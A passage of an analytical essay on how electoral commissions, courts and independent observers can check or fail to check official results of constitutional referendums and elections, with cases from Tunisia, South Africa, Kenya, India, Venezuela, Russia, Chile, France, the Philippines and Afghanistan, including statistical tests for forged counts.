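A committee under the law professor Sadok Belaid gave Saied a draft constitution on 20 June. Ten days later Saied published a text so different that Belaid publicly disowned it. Saied's text let the president appoint and dismiss the government, and it weakened parliament. He issued a corrected version on 8 July, during the campaign. The commission eventually announced that 94.6 per cent had voted yes on a turnout of about 30 per cent. The referendum decree had set no minimum turnout.

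Much of the opposition had boycotted the vote, so an honest count might have given a similar percentage. The new commission's conduct before polling day is more concerning. It kept to Saied's timetable even though the text changed during the campaign. A commission that did not owe its seats to him could have objected to the change or asked for more time.

### Two courts that refused

South Africa's parties agreed on a standard for the final constitution before anyone drafted it. The African National Congress (ANC) wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution. The governing National Party, which expected to lose the election, wanted guarantees first. Under their compromise, the interim constitution of 1993 let an elected assembly write the final text but required the text to comply with 34 principles. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that it complied with all of them, and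 the assembly could not amend the principles or the certification requirement.

The assembly adopted a text in May 1996 with more than four-fifths of its members in favour. On 6 September the court refused to certify it. The court found most of the text acceptable but listed several failures. One was that the provinces had substantially less power than the principles required. Another was that a bare majority of the lower house could remove the Auditor-General and the Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates the government. The court held that this did not safeguard these reviewers' independence, as the principles required. The assembly raised the threshold to two-thirds and corrected the other faults, and the court certified the new version on 4 December.

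President Nelson Mandela of the ANC had appointed all eleven judges, choosing six from a list drawn up by a judicial commission. But the judges served single seven-year terms, and neither he nor the assembly could dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. The assembly was the two houses of the ordinary parliament sitting together, an arrangement Elster advised against, but South Africa's review was still better than Venezuela's.

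The refusal delayed the ANC by only three months and required some amendments, so it did not severely test the court's authority. Kenya's courts faced more resistance. In 2018 President Uhuru Kenyatta made peace with his main rival, Raila Odinga, and their Building Bridges Initiative produced a bill to amend the 2010 constitution. The bill would have created the office of prime minister and 70 new parliamentary constituencies. Its sponsors presented it as a popular initiative, a route the constitution gives citizens who collect a million signatures. More than 40 of the 47 county assemblies and both houses of parliament approved it.

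On 13 May 2021 five High Court judges stopped the bill before it reached a referendum. They ruled that a president could not use the popular initiative, which was a route for citizens. They also held that the constitution had a basic structure that only the people could alter, by exercising their constituent power through civic education, public consultation, a constituent assembly and then a referendum. The judges were using the doctrine of constituent power to restrain politicians, whereas in Venezuela it had freed an assembly from judicial control. The Court of Appeal largely agreed with them in August. On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the basic-structure argument but still held that Kenyatta could not start a popular initiative, which was enough to end the bill.

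Kenyatta could hold up judges' promotions, though he could not remove judges from the bench. Three weeks after the High Court ruling, he appointed 34 judges whom a judicial commission had recommended and left out six, including two who had sat on the Building Bridges case. He had been refusing the commission's list since 2019, citing doubts about integrity, so the ruling may not have been the reason he left those two out.

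### What the refusals had in common

The South African and Kenyan courts applied criteria that existed before the drafters began, and the drafters could not remove the judges. Both courts could also block the text rather than only advise against it.

None of these conditions is enough alone. The Philippine court had a written standard, and six justices found that Marcos had not met it. Venezuela's Supreme Court had the power to refuse and used it in the spring, but by the autumn the assembly could dismiss its judges. Even in democracies, electoral commissions often lack the power to refuse. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Management Survey Europe Report* (2020) surveyed European election authorities about several specific powers. Only nine had the most common one, the power to order a recount.

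Politics could explain part of the difference. The ANC held fewer than two-thirds of the seats in South Africa's assembly, so it needed other parties' votes and had reason to keep its bargain with them. Kenyatta's deputy, William Ruto, opposed the Building Bridges bill. Marcos, by contrast, governed under martial law, and Saied had already closed parliament. A rule that judges cannot be removed protects them only while somebody powerful is willing to enforce it. Five cases are too few to show how much protection the rule adds when political conditions are unfavorable.

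### Do independent commissions improve elections?

Researchers have compared far more countries than that, but their results are mixed. Van Ham and Lindberg (2015), in *When Guardians Matter Most*, started from conflicting earlier findings and looked for the conditions under which a commission's design makes a difference. Regional studies had linked independent commissions to better elections in Latin America and Africa. Global studies had found a very weak or even negative relationship, as van Ham and Garnett also report in *Building Better Electoral Management*. They suspected that much of the conflict came from poor data on how countries design their commissions.

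Later work distinguishes formal independence from independence in practice. Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* (2019) reports that elections have significantly higher integrity where commissions can operate independently of the government. But a commission's formal design is only weakly related to whether it can operate this way. Legal reform should therefore be one of several measures.

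In a global comparison, formal independence could be associated with worse elections even if it does no harm, because countries with a history of fraud have more reason to set up an independent commission. Several old democracies, such as Denmark, let a ministry organise elections because few people there distrust it. Labels can also be misleading. Tunisia's commission kept the word "independent" in its name after Saied had appointed all its members.

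The stronger finding, about independence in practice, also has a weakness, because researchers often rely on experts to rate both the commission and the election. An expert who believes that a government stole an election will probably give its commission a low mark too. A government that intends to hold a fair election also has less reason to interfere with the commission. So the evidence is good reason to doubt that a new appointment rule will be enough, but it does not show that appointment rules are irrelevant, and in Tunisia the president took control of the commission by changing the rule.

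### India's dispute over who chooses the commissioners

Under India's constitution, the president appoints election commissioners, subject to any law Parliament makes. For seven decades Parliament passed no such law, so the government of the day chose them. According to The Indian Express' *Election Commission like ‘guardian of democracy’*, the government filled a long-vacant post in November 2022, while the Supreme Court was hearing a challenge to this system. It completed the process in a day, which the judges said left them "mystified".

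In March 2023 five judges ruled in that case, *Anoop Baranwal*, that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice of India should advise on appointments until Parliament passed a law. Parliament did so later that year, and replaced the Chief Justice on the panel with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates.

The government therefore has two of the three places. *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) reproduces the disputed sections, which also give the government influence over the shortlist. The law minister and two senior civil servants draw up five names, though the panel may choose somebody else. An appointment is valid even if a seat on the panel is vacant. In February 2025 the panel met to choose the current chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. The opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, submitted a note of dissent asking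 the government to wait for the court, but the appointment went ahead.

The challengers say that nothing has changed in substance since before 2023. Their lawyer, Vijay Hansaria, said that the prime minister and a minister whom the prime minister picks still choose the election commissioners (The Indian Express, *Wasn’t judgment on appointing CEC/ECs meant for short period*). The challengers argue that free and fair elections are part of the constitution's basic structure, and that Parliament could undo *Anoop Baranwal* only by amending the constitution.

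The best argument for the law comes from *Anoop Baranwal* itself, which created the panel only until Parliament acted. In May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court examines validity of excluding CJI from Election Commission selection panel*, the two judges hearing the case asked how a ruling meant to fill a gap could still apply once Parliament had filled it. Justice Dipankar Datta's questions also brought out that an official committee under a former Chief Justice had not proposed a seat for the Chief Justice in 2002. But the bench also criticised Parliament, describing its decades of delay as the "tyranny of the elected".

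Elster's idea of institutional interest applies to the court as well as the government. In *Anoop Baranwal*, the judges designed an appointment panel and gave their own chief a seat on it. The Chief Justice already helps choose the head of India's federal investigation agency, so the seat had a precedent. Still, the Supreme Court hears challenges to the Election Commission's actions, so it would be reviewing people its own head had helped select. A panel on which neither the government nor the court could decide alone, or a rule that the opposition leader must agree, would meet the challengers' main complaint without creating this conflict of interest.

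The constitution protects the chief election commissioner from removal in the same way as a Supreme Court judge, but the other commissioners can lose their posts on the chief's recommendation. The most senior of them usually becomes chief by custom, so a commissioner who wants that post has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls the panel.

The government's lawyers argued late in the hearings that the case raised a substantial constitutional question, which only a bench of at least five judges could decide. The challengers objected that the government had not said so at the start. The two judges disagreed on 23 September 2026 about whether to send the case to a larger bench, according to *SC delivers split verdict on plea seeking Constitution Bench reference* (Mohanty, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court refers pleas challenging 2023 law on CEC, EC appointments* instead reported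 a referral to five judges. The case now goes to the Chief Justice for directions, while the 2023 law stays in force.

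## Votes whose records outsiders could not check

A government that appoints the electoral commission can have it announce a false result. Whether anyone can prove this afterwards depends on which records of the count survive and who holds them.

### From ballot to announced result

In most national votes the figures pass through three sets of hands. Officials at each polling station count the ballots, write the result on a tally sheet and sign it. A district or regional office collects the sheets and adds them up, often by typing them into a national database. The electoral commission then adds up the regions and announces the total. If $t_i$ is the number of yes votes on the sheet from station $i$, and $r$ stands for a region, the announced total $T$ should be

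$$T = \sum_{r} \sum_{i \in r} t_i$$

Anyone with a copy of every sheet can do this sum on a home computer. A government that wants a larger $T$ must therefore either corrupt the sheets or stop people from seeing enough of them to do the sum.

One official can add a million votes to a national total in a minute, and few others need to know. But the false total no longer matches the polling stations' tally sheets, so anyone with a full set of copies can expose it. Stuffing a million extra ballots into boxes takes thousands of accomplices, but it is harder to expose because the tally sheets still match what is in the boxes. Station officials can also count the ballots correctly and write down a different result, which takes an observer in the room or a recount to reveal.

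The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes how votes there are cast, counted and reported. The voter chooses on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper slip, which the voter checks and drops into a box. After the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet, sends its results to one of two national centres in Caracas, and prints more copies for the parties' agents. Staff then open the boxes for at least half of the machines and count the slips in public. At the national centre, party agents can follow the progress of the transmission but cannot see any votes. Only three officials of the National Electoral Council can see the totals, and the website shows no results until the council decides to publish them.

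### France, 1800

Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799 and then asked Frenchmen to approve a new constitution. They voted in public by signing registers. The interior ministry, under Napoleon's brother Lucien, put the result at 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against.

Nobody outside the ministry could check that total at the time. The historian Claude Langlois examined the returns in the archives and concluded in 1972 that the true yes vote was about 1.5 million, roughly half the official figure. Lucien's staff had padded the totals for the departments and added hundreds of thousands of army votes, most of which soldiers had never cast.

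The finding is about as firm as such findings get, because Langlois could compare what local officials had sent to Paris with what Paris announced. He could correct the ministry's totals, but he could not correct for the effect of making voters sign their names in front of a local official. Even by his count, the constitution won an enormous majority, so the ministry didn't need the extra votes to win. But three million supporters made a new regime look much more secure than half that number would have.

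### Chile, 1980

General Augusto Pinochet's military government abolished the electoral registers that Chileans would have needed to check any later vote. According to doc.surf's *1980 Chilean constitutional referendum*, a decree law of November 1973 declared them all void, and a decree of June 1974 dealt with their destruction. When Pinochet held a national "consultation" in January 1978, he refused to call it a plebiscite because, he said, a plebiscite needed electoral registers, an electoral law and proper places to vote. In September 1980 he held a plebiscite on a new constitution without registers or an electoral law, and with political parties banned.

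Voters gave a single yes-or-no answer on the permanent text, the rules for a transition of eight or nine years, and Pinochet's continuation as president. The government announced that about 67 per cent had voted yes. Eduardo Frei, a former president who led the opposition to the text, had argued beforehand that the vote could not be valid. The government had destroyed the electoral registers nearly seven years earlier, and he believed its failure to rebuild them was deliberate.

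A register limits how many votes a station can plausibly report, and it lets officials cross off each person who has voted. Without one, people can vote at several stations, and nobody can tell afterwards how many votes a station should have had. Chilean scholars have re-examined the plebiscite, including Eduardo Hamuy in 1987 and the political scientist Claudio Fuentes on its fortieth anniversary, but they cannot check the voters against a register, because there was none.

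The nearest substitute is a census. A province that reports more votes than it has adults has reported a false count, but this test catches only crude inflation. If 80 per cent of adults really voted, officials could inflate the count by a quarter before it exceeded the adult population. Critics can therefore show beyond doubt that the 1980 result could not be checked, but how far it was false is much less certain. No archive is likely to settle that question as neatly as Langlois settled the French one.

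### Venezuela, 2017

In July 2017, under President Nicolás Maduro, Venezuelans elected another constituent assembly, eighteen years after the one that had served his predecessor, Hugo Chávez. The opposition boycotted the vote, so the main argument was about turnout. The electoral council said 8.1 million people had voted, which CGTN's *Venezuelan election turnout figures manipulated, says election company* gives as 41.53 per cent of the electorate. The council did not publish results by polling station.

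Three days later, Antonio Mugica told a London press conference that the council had overstated turnout by at least one million votes, DW reported. Mugica headed Smartmatic, which had provided Venezuela's voting technology since 2004, and he said the automated system had allowed his company to detect the difference. According to Gulf Times' *Venezuelan poll turnout figures manipulated by 1mn votes*, he would not say directly whether the overstatement had changed the result.

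The council's president, Tibisay Lucena, dismissed the estimate as irresponsible. Jamaica Observer's *Venezuela electoral authority rejects vote manipulation charge* (2017) quotes her as saying that the council "exclusively" handled the data and that Smartmatic only provided services and technical support. If she was right, nobody outside the council could check its figure, so her statement gave little reason to believe it.

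One million may be a large underestimate. WIC News' *Venezuela manipulated turnout figure, says election company* (2017) relays a Reuters report, based on internal election data, that only 3.7 million people had voted by 5.30 in the afternoon. The council had extended voting until seven. On its figure, 4.4 million people would have had to vote in the last ninety minutes. Take away Smartmatic's million and that still leaves 3.4 million, nearly as many as had voted in the whole day until then. (The opposition's estimate of two to three million for the entire day doesn't fit the leaked figure either.)

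I trust Smartmatic more on the direction of the error than on its size. The company ran the machines and lost Venezuela as a customer over the dispute, although it also had a reputation to protect in other countries. Outsiders could not repeat its comparison without results by polling station. The boycott made the result even harder to check. Smartmatic pointed out that party representatives normally watch the results as they come in, but the opposition had sent nobody this time, Scripps News reported.

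### Venezuela, 2024

In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the opposition sent agents to polling stations. Its candidate was Edmundo González, because the authorities had barred María Corina Machado, who had won its primary. For the first time, the electoral council required party agents to be registered voters at the station where they served. Some stations turned opposition agents away or refused them copies of the tally sheet, but most agents got their copies.

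The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) records that the electronic transmission of results stopped abruptly a few hours after the polls closed, with no explanation to the candidates. Early on 29 July the council's president announced that Maduro had won by 5,150,092 votes to 4,445,978, or 51.2 per cent to 44.2, with 80 per cent of stations reporting. On 2 August he gave final figures of 6,408,844 and 5,326,104. He made both announcements orally, and the council published no station results or tally sheets. It also cancelled three post-election audits, including one that would have compared the memory of sampled machines with their paper slips and the central totals.

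The council blamed a cyberattack. The Carter Center found it implausible that an attack had affected the transmission system, which the council had earlier described as having no connection to the internet. If the attack had only disabled the website, the council could have given the parties the results on a flash drive. The four-member UN panel, which the council had invited, wrote that it knew of no precedent in contemporary democratic elections for announcing an outcome without publishing details or giving the candidates tabulated results. Venezuela's foreign minister called the panel's report a series of lies, according to VOA.

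The opposition scanned its agents' copies of the tally sheets and posted them online. It had sheets from 24,532 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7 per cent. They showed 7,156,462 votes for González and 3,241,461 for Maduro, with González ahead in every state.

The missing sheets were not a random sample, so the Carter Center tried the assumption most favourable to Maduro. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. Suppose that every one of them turned out and voted for him:

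$$3{,}241{,}461 + 3{,}576{,}544 = 6{,}818{,}005 < 7{,}156{,}462$$

González still wins, with 50.2 per cent to 47.8. A simpler comparison is stronger evidence against the official result. The sheets from four-fifths of the stations contain 1.8 million more votes for González than the council gave him in the whole country. The other stations cannot explain the difference, because their votes could not lower his total.

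The government's remaining answer was that the opposition had forged the sheets. The Carter Center examined several originals and found the security paper, the signatures of staff and agents, and the codes that each machine prints to identify its results. The UN panel found the same features on a small sample, though it did not try to check vote totals. The Center also compared the opposition's database with photographs of the sheets for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. If 3 per cent of the entries were wrong, a sample of that size would miss the errors about one time in twenty, but so few errors would not come close to overturning a lead of almost 37 points. Maduro's party also had agents at the stations. According to CBS News, Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told diplomats that these agents had collected the same information. Neither the party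 nor the council produced any of it in reply.

The first official announcement also looks odd by itself. Together with 462,704 votes for the other candidates, the figures add up to 10,058,774. The three announced totals are exactly 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 per cent of that number, each rounded to the nearest vote. In a real count, each candidate's total has about a one in ten thousand chance of matching a tenth of a percentage point this closely. The third total follows from the other two, so the chance of all three matching is about one in a hundred million. Somebody almost certainly calculated the votes from the percentages. A press officer who had only the total and some rounded percentages might have done this innocently, but even then the candidate totals that the council's president read out were not the actual counts.

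On 31 July, Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to review the election. The council had said it could not publish the polling station results, but it apparently gave them to the judges. The tribunal released videos of masked staff looking through what seemed to be tally sheets, but it published no method or evidence and did not let opposition agents attend. It confirmed Maduro's victory on 22 August.

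### Round percentages in Russia, 2020

Russia's electoral commission publishes results for each polling station, so anyone can add them up, and they match the announced total. Any false figure therefore has to enter earlier, either at the polling station or when a district office types in the station's result sheet.

On 1 July 2020 Russians finished a week of voting on 206 constitutional amendments, which they had to accept or reject together. One allowed Vladimir Putin to run for president twice more. Irisova (2020) gives the official result as 77.92 per cent in favour and 21.27 per cent against, on a turnout of almost 68 per cent. Some people voted at makeshift stations in streets and courtyards, and about four-fifths of the voters took part before the main day, according to official figures cited in Riddle's *Where was the people's will in Russia's referendum*. Independent observers could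 watch little of this.

*Suspect peaks in Russia's "referendum" results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2020) examines how often the results from the 96,765 stations worked out to a whole-number percentage. Russian tally sheets record numbers of ballots, not percentages, so officials who want to report 85.0 per cent yes from 1,020 ballots have to write down 867, which looks like any other number. If unusually many stations come out at 85.0 per cent and too few at 85.3, this suggests that people chose the percentage first and calculated the ballot counts from it.

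The same three researchers had set out the test in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (2014). They count a station if its turnout or the winner's share lies within 0.05 points of a whole number. That window covers a tenth of all possible values, so by chance one would expect

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^2 = 0.19$$

or 19 per cent of stations. Since the real proportion depends somewhat on the size of the stations, they simulated it. A computer took each station's reported turnout and vote share as its true ones and had every voter there decide independently, at random, with those probabilities. With 1,000 voters and a turnout of 60 per cent, the simulated turnout typically misses 60 by about a point and a half, which smooths away any artificial pile-up on whole numbers. They ran this 10,000 times for each election. The results for 2000 and 2003 fell within the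 range that chance produced. From 2004 on, every election had at least several hundred more whole-number stations than expected. In 2020 the excess was 3,670 stations, the highest in any federal election of the Putin era.

Small polling stations can produce peaks without fraud. If only twelve people vote, results of a half, two-thirds and three-quarters are common. *On statistical researches of parliament elections in Russian Federation, 04.12.2011* (2012) showed that some of the peaks critics had noticed in an earlier Russian election came partly from small stations. Kobak and his colleagues left out stations with fewer than 100 registered voters. Their simulation also used each station's real size, so any peaks caused by small numbers of voters would have appeared in the simulated results too.

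The excess shrank only slightly when Kobak and colleagues removed every station with a relevant count ending in zero. They did this because tired officials might round their counts to the nearest ten, which is illegal but not necessarily fraudulent. Families who vote alike do not explain the excess either, because they make station results more scattered, and simulations with groups of up to ten voters produced no excess. The researchers also excluded stations at airports and railway terminals, which officially report a turnout of 100 per cent because they have no fixed list of voters. Finally, they checked half-percentages such as 84.5, which nobody would bother to aim for, and found nothing unusual.

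In the town of Klintsy, almost all the odd-numbered polling stations reported a turnout of 90.0 per cent, and almost all the even-numbered ones reported 91.0 per cent. I can't think of an innocent explanation for this pattern.

The test misses forged results that are not round numbers, such as 85.3 per cent. The 3,670 stations are only about 4 per cent of the total, so the peaks prove that officials forged results but do not show how many votes they invented.

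### Turnout and the yes share

A second method tries to estimate that number. Plot each station as a point, with turnout along one axis and the yes share along the other. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) explains that the main cloud of points should be roughly round or oval if the two are not linked in some complicated way. Ballot stuffing distorts it because each added ballot raises both figures. If $V$ people are on a station's list, $G$ of them vote and $Y$ vote yes, then adding $s$ false yes ballots changes the turnout and the yes share to

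$$\frac{G+s}{V} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{Y+s}{G+s}$$

In an invented example, a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 430 vote and 280 vote yes, so turnout is 43 per cent and the yes share is 65 per cent. Adding 300 yes ballots raises turnout to 73 per cent and the yes share to 79 per cent. If officials instead change no votes to yes votes, the yes share rises but turnout stays the same. *Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (2012) therefore includes both practices in its model of fraud, along with a separate term for more extreme cases.

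The plot of Russia's 2020 results has two clusters. One centres on a turnout of about 43 per cent and a yes share of about 65 per cent. In the other, turnout is at least 70 per cent and the yes share at least 75 per cent. The whole-number peaks occur only in the second cluster, which is the best reason to think that it consists largely of forged results. The official national result lies between the two clusters, where few stations reported similar figures.

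However, turnout and support for a government can rise together without fraud. Villagers may both vote more and like the president more than city people do, and regions differ as well. To account for this, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2012), in *Statistical anomalies in 2011-2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, separated town from country and then looked inside single districts. For the parliamentary election of December 2011, the correlation between turnout and the share of the ruling party, United Russia, was 0.68 across the country and 0.44 in urban areas alone, so the difference between town and country explained some of the correlation but far from all of it. The correlation was strong in some regions and missing in others, and where it was strong it also appeared within individual districts.

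Moscow provides better evidence than any of these correlations. In December 2011, United Russia's share of the vote there rose steeply with turnout. Large protests followed, and volunteer observers and webcams covered the presidential election three months later. The city's population had hardly changed, but more people were watching the count. This time Putin did slightly worse where turnout was high, and the typical spread of results between polling stations in a Moscow district fell from 12 points to 4.

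To estimate the number of false votes, the researchers assumed that honest votes for the winner follow the same pattern across turnout levels as votes for everyone else. They fitted this pattern at the low-turnout stations and counted the winner's votes above it at other stations as suspect. In 2011, about 11 million of United Russia's 32.4 million votes were suspect by this method. The researchers called this an upper estimate, because some of the link between turnout and the winner's votes may have been natural, and wrote that statistics alone cannot prove fraud.

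Shpilkin estimated that up to 22 million votes in 2020 may have been fraudulent, and that the real result was 65 per cent yes on a turnout of 42 to 43 per cent, according to The Moscow Times (2020). These figures are not quite consistent. Removing 22 million yes votes from the official total leaves yes at about 69 per cent, and reaching 65 per cent would require removing some 28 million. The newspaper says his data covered 88 million votes, more than were cast in the whole country. It probably meant registered voters in an incomplete set of returns, in which case 22 million is too low for the whole country.

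Yes still won on either number, but the false votes made the mandate look larger, as in France in 1800. Officially, about 53 per cent of all registered voters approved the amendments, but if Shpilkin is right, about 28 per cent did.

Statisticians have disagreed about other votes. *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2011) recounts that some found evidence of fraud in the returns from Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum and others found none. Their conclusions depended heavily on what they assumed about honest voting. *Elections in Russia, 1991-2008* (2016) mentions a claim, also based on unusual patterns, that turnout in Russia's 1993 constitutional referendum fell short of the required 50 per cent, but the experts who made it had examined only 15 per cent of the districts. The 2020 finding is stronger because it covers the whole country and because two different kinds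 of anomaly appear at the same stations.

### Records that outlasted the government's control

In three of these cases, somebody the government could not silence held or had seen a record. The French returns stayed in the state archives, but by the time Langlois read them, the Bonapartes had been out of power for a century. Smartmatic knew the turnout figure was false because it ran the machines. In 2024, tens of thousands of party agents each held one sheet of paper, and the government could not confiscate them all in one night. Chile is the counterexample, because the government had destroyed the registers, leaving little for opponents or historians to find.

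Russia fits less well, because its election commission published the evidence itself. It may have thought that detailed results would look more convincing than none. Once researchers had downloaded the files, the commission could not withdraw them, but the researchers could analyse only the figures that officials had chosen to report. Statisticians can show that thousands of Russian tally sheets are suspect but can seldom say what any one of them should have contained, whereas the Venezuelan opposition could show that a particular tally sheet contradicted a particular official total.

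None of these discoveries removed anyone from office. Langlois published more than 150 years after Napoleon's fall. The assembly elected in 2017 took its seats despite Smartmatic's statement. In 2024 more than twenty governments and international organisations asked Venezuela for the full results. Maduro's government expelled the diplomats of seven countries and arrested well over a thousand people. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Putin stood again in 2024, as the amendment allowed. Pinochet stayed in office under the 1980 constitution until after he lost a plebiscite in 1988. By then his opponents had voter registers and their own parallel count.

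## Counts and audits that do not depend on the authorities

The Venezuelan opposition could contradict the official result in 2024 because it had arranged before the vote to collect the tally sheets. Most groups cannot put an agent in every polling station, but they can test an announced result by sending observers to a random sample of stations. Where voters mark paper ballots and the law requires someone to check them, checking a few hundred is sometimes enough to confirm who won.

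### How a parallel count works

A parallel count is an independent total or estimate of the vote that relies on results recorded at polling stations. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) describes the version that uses a sample, which election monitors also call a quick count. It works like this:

1. The organisers take a full list of polling stations and draw some of them at random.
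2. They train observers and post them at the chosen stations for the whole of election day.
3. When officials at a station finish counting, the observer copies the result from the tally sheet.
4. The observer phones or radios the figures to the organisers' own data centre, so they never pass through a government office.
5. The organisers work out each candidate's share of the sampled votes, add a margin of error and compare it with the official result.

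The National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that trains election monitors, explains in *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* how to draw a random sample of polling stations without a computer. Its example is Peru's presidential election of 2001, where the organisers needed 1,020 of the country's 90,780 stations, or one in 89. They could put the list in random order, write the numbers 1 to 89 on slips of paper and draw one from a hat. If they drew 54, they would take the 54th station on the list, the 143rd and every 89th one after that.

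Unlike an exit poll, which depends on what voters choose to tell a stranger, a parallel count uses the officials' own figures. If somebody stuffs the ballot boxes or the officials write down a false result, the parallel count will reproduce the fraud. Observers therefore also report on how the voting went. According to NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count*, these reports have the same margins of error as the vote figures, because they come from the same random stations. If observers see ballot stuffing at 90 stations out of 900, it probably happened at about a tenth of stations nationwide, unless officials behaved differently because somebody was watching.

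The method still depends partly on the government. The list of stations usually comes from the electoral commission, which can hide what happens at some stations by leaving them off. Officials can also turn observers away. The organisers have to keep their sample secret until the polls close, because a government that knew which 900 stations were in it could cheat only at the others.

### How many stations are enough

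The precision of the estimate depends on how many stations the organisers sample and how much the results differ from one station to another. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a candidate's share between stations and $n$ is the number of stations in the sample, then for stations of roughly equal size the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points and 900 stations, this gives

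$$SE = \frac{15}{\sqrt{900}} = 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about one point either way. If the sample puts a candidate on 47 per cent and the commission announces 52, the gap is ten standard errors, and chance can't explain it.

The sample needed depends on how close the race is and hardly at all on the size of the country. In a two-way contest, each point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the margin of error on the lead is about two points, twice the margin on each candidate's share. A sample of 900 stations could easily confirm a result of 55 to 45, but would be too small to show who had won at 50.5 to 49.5.

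NDI calculated a much smaller margin for Peru, but it is too small because the calculation treats the sample as individual voters instead of whole stations. A random sample of 163,185 voters would have a margin of 0.32 points at the 99 per cent confidence level, and with about 160 voters per station that comes to 1,020 stations. But the organisers draw whole stations, and neighbours tend to vote alike, so 160 voters from one village give a much less precise estimate than 160 from all over the country. If Peruvian stations differed by 15 points, as in the example above, the margin for 1,020 of them would have been about 1.2 points. NDI accepts that the true margin is wider than its calculation shows. Organisers can narrow it by sampling each region separately. If stations within a region differ by only 10 points, the standard error for 900 stations falls to a third of a point.

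Missing reports are a bigger danger than a small sample. According to NDI, no large parallel count has ever received results from every station in its sample, and groups running their first one get about 75 per cent of the results within three hours or so. The missing stations are usually the remote ones. If a quarter of the sample is missing and the government did 20 points better there than elsewhere, the estimate of its share will be five points too low, which is ten times the standard error in the example above. A larger sample with the same gaps would be just as wrong. NDI advises organisers to draw extra stations from the start and to put at least half of them in the countryside.

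### Chile, 1988

Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on a single presidential candidate, and the military commanders chose Pinochet. This time there were electoral registers, and more than seven million people signed up. The opposition's campaign for a No vote recruited agents for polling tables across the country and had them send the results to its own computer centre. A civic group, the Committee for Free Elections, ran a separate count from a sample.

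The vote took place on 5 October. Early that evening the interior ministry announced that Yes was well ahead, based on results from fewer than a hundred of some 22,000 polling tables. It then published very little for hours, while the opposition released figures that showed No winning. Shortly after midnight the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters outside the presidential palace that No seemed to have won. The government admitted defeat in the small hours. In the final count, No had about 56 per cent of the valid votes and Yes about 44.

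A lead of twelve points was easy to detect, and the opposition had a good estimate while the ministry was still releasing fragmentary results. That made announcing a Yes victory very risky. But the parallel counts could not make Pinochet leave. Matthei later said that Pinochet had asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night, and that they refused. If they had agreed, the opposition would have had an accurate count but no way to enforce it, like the Venezuelan opposition in 2024.

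### The Philippines, 1986

Ferdinand Marcos, who had replaced a plebiscite with village assemblies in 1973, called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986 and ran against Corazon Aquino. The citizens' group NAMFREL sent hundreds of thousands of volunteers to the polling stations and tried to add up the results from every precinct. The results it obtained, from about 70 per cent of precincts, put Aquino ahead by roughly 7.8 million votes to 7.1 million. The National Assembly, where Marcos's party had a majority, declared that he had won by about 10.8 million to 9.3 million.

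NAMFREL's figures could not disprove this. If the official totals were right, Marcos won the precincts missing from NAMFREL's count by about 3.7 million votes to 1.5 million. That margin is lopsided, but he had strongholds, and NAMFREL's volunteers had the most trouble in places his allies controlled. He needed only about 57 per cent of the votes in the missing precincts to overtake Aquino. Those precincts could therefore explain the difference between the two counts, whereas the missing stations in Venezuela in 2024 could not explain the difference there.

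A random sample would have served NAMFREL better. Marcos's official share of the vote was about 54 per cent, and 900 precincts chosen at random could have shown whether his real share was within a point or so of that, provided observers could reach all 900.

The best evidence against the official count came from people who worked on it. On the night of 9 February, about thirty of the electoral commission's computer operators walked out of its tabulation centre in Manila in front of journalists and foreign observers. They said the totals on the public scoreboard did not match those in their computers. They could not say who had won either, since the count was far from complete, but they had seen a stage of it that volunteers at polling stations could not. The assembly proclaimed Marcos the winner anyway on 15 February. Ten days later he fled the country, after part of the army had rebelled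 and huge crowds had come out to protect the rebels.

### Photographing tally sheets in Afghanistan

In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) used an experiment during Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010 to test whether the prospect of an outside check prevents fraud. The question cannot be answered from the elections in Chile and the Philippines, because nobody knows how officials there would have behaved if they had not expected a check.

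Afghan officials counted the votes at each polling centre, posted one copy of the results form outside and sent another to a provincial office. The provincial stage took about a month, and anyone who could alter the forms there could change the result. Callen and Long's staff photographed the posted forms on the morning after the election and later compared them with the figures on the electoral commission's website. The two sets of figures should have matched, but they differed at 78 per cent of the 346 polling stations for which the researchers had both sets.

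The researchers chose 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals for the experiment. Afghanistan was at war, so they used only places that the security forces considered safe. On election day they delivered a letter to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, explaining that researchers would photograph the results forms the next day and look for changes. The other managers received no letter and had no way of knowing about the photographs.

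The clearest effect was on theft. Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 18.9 per cent of the centres without a letter and 8.1 per cent of those with one. Field staff learned who had taken the materials by asking people who lived nearby, so some of the reports may be wrong. A manager who knows that someone will come to photograph the form has a reason to stop an agent from taking it.

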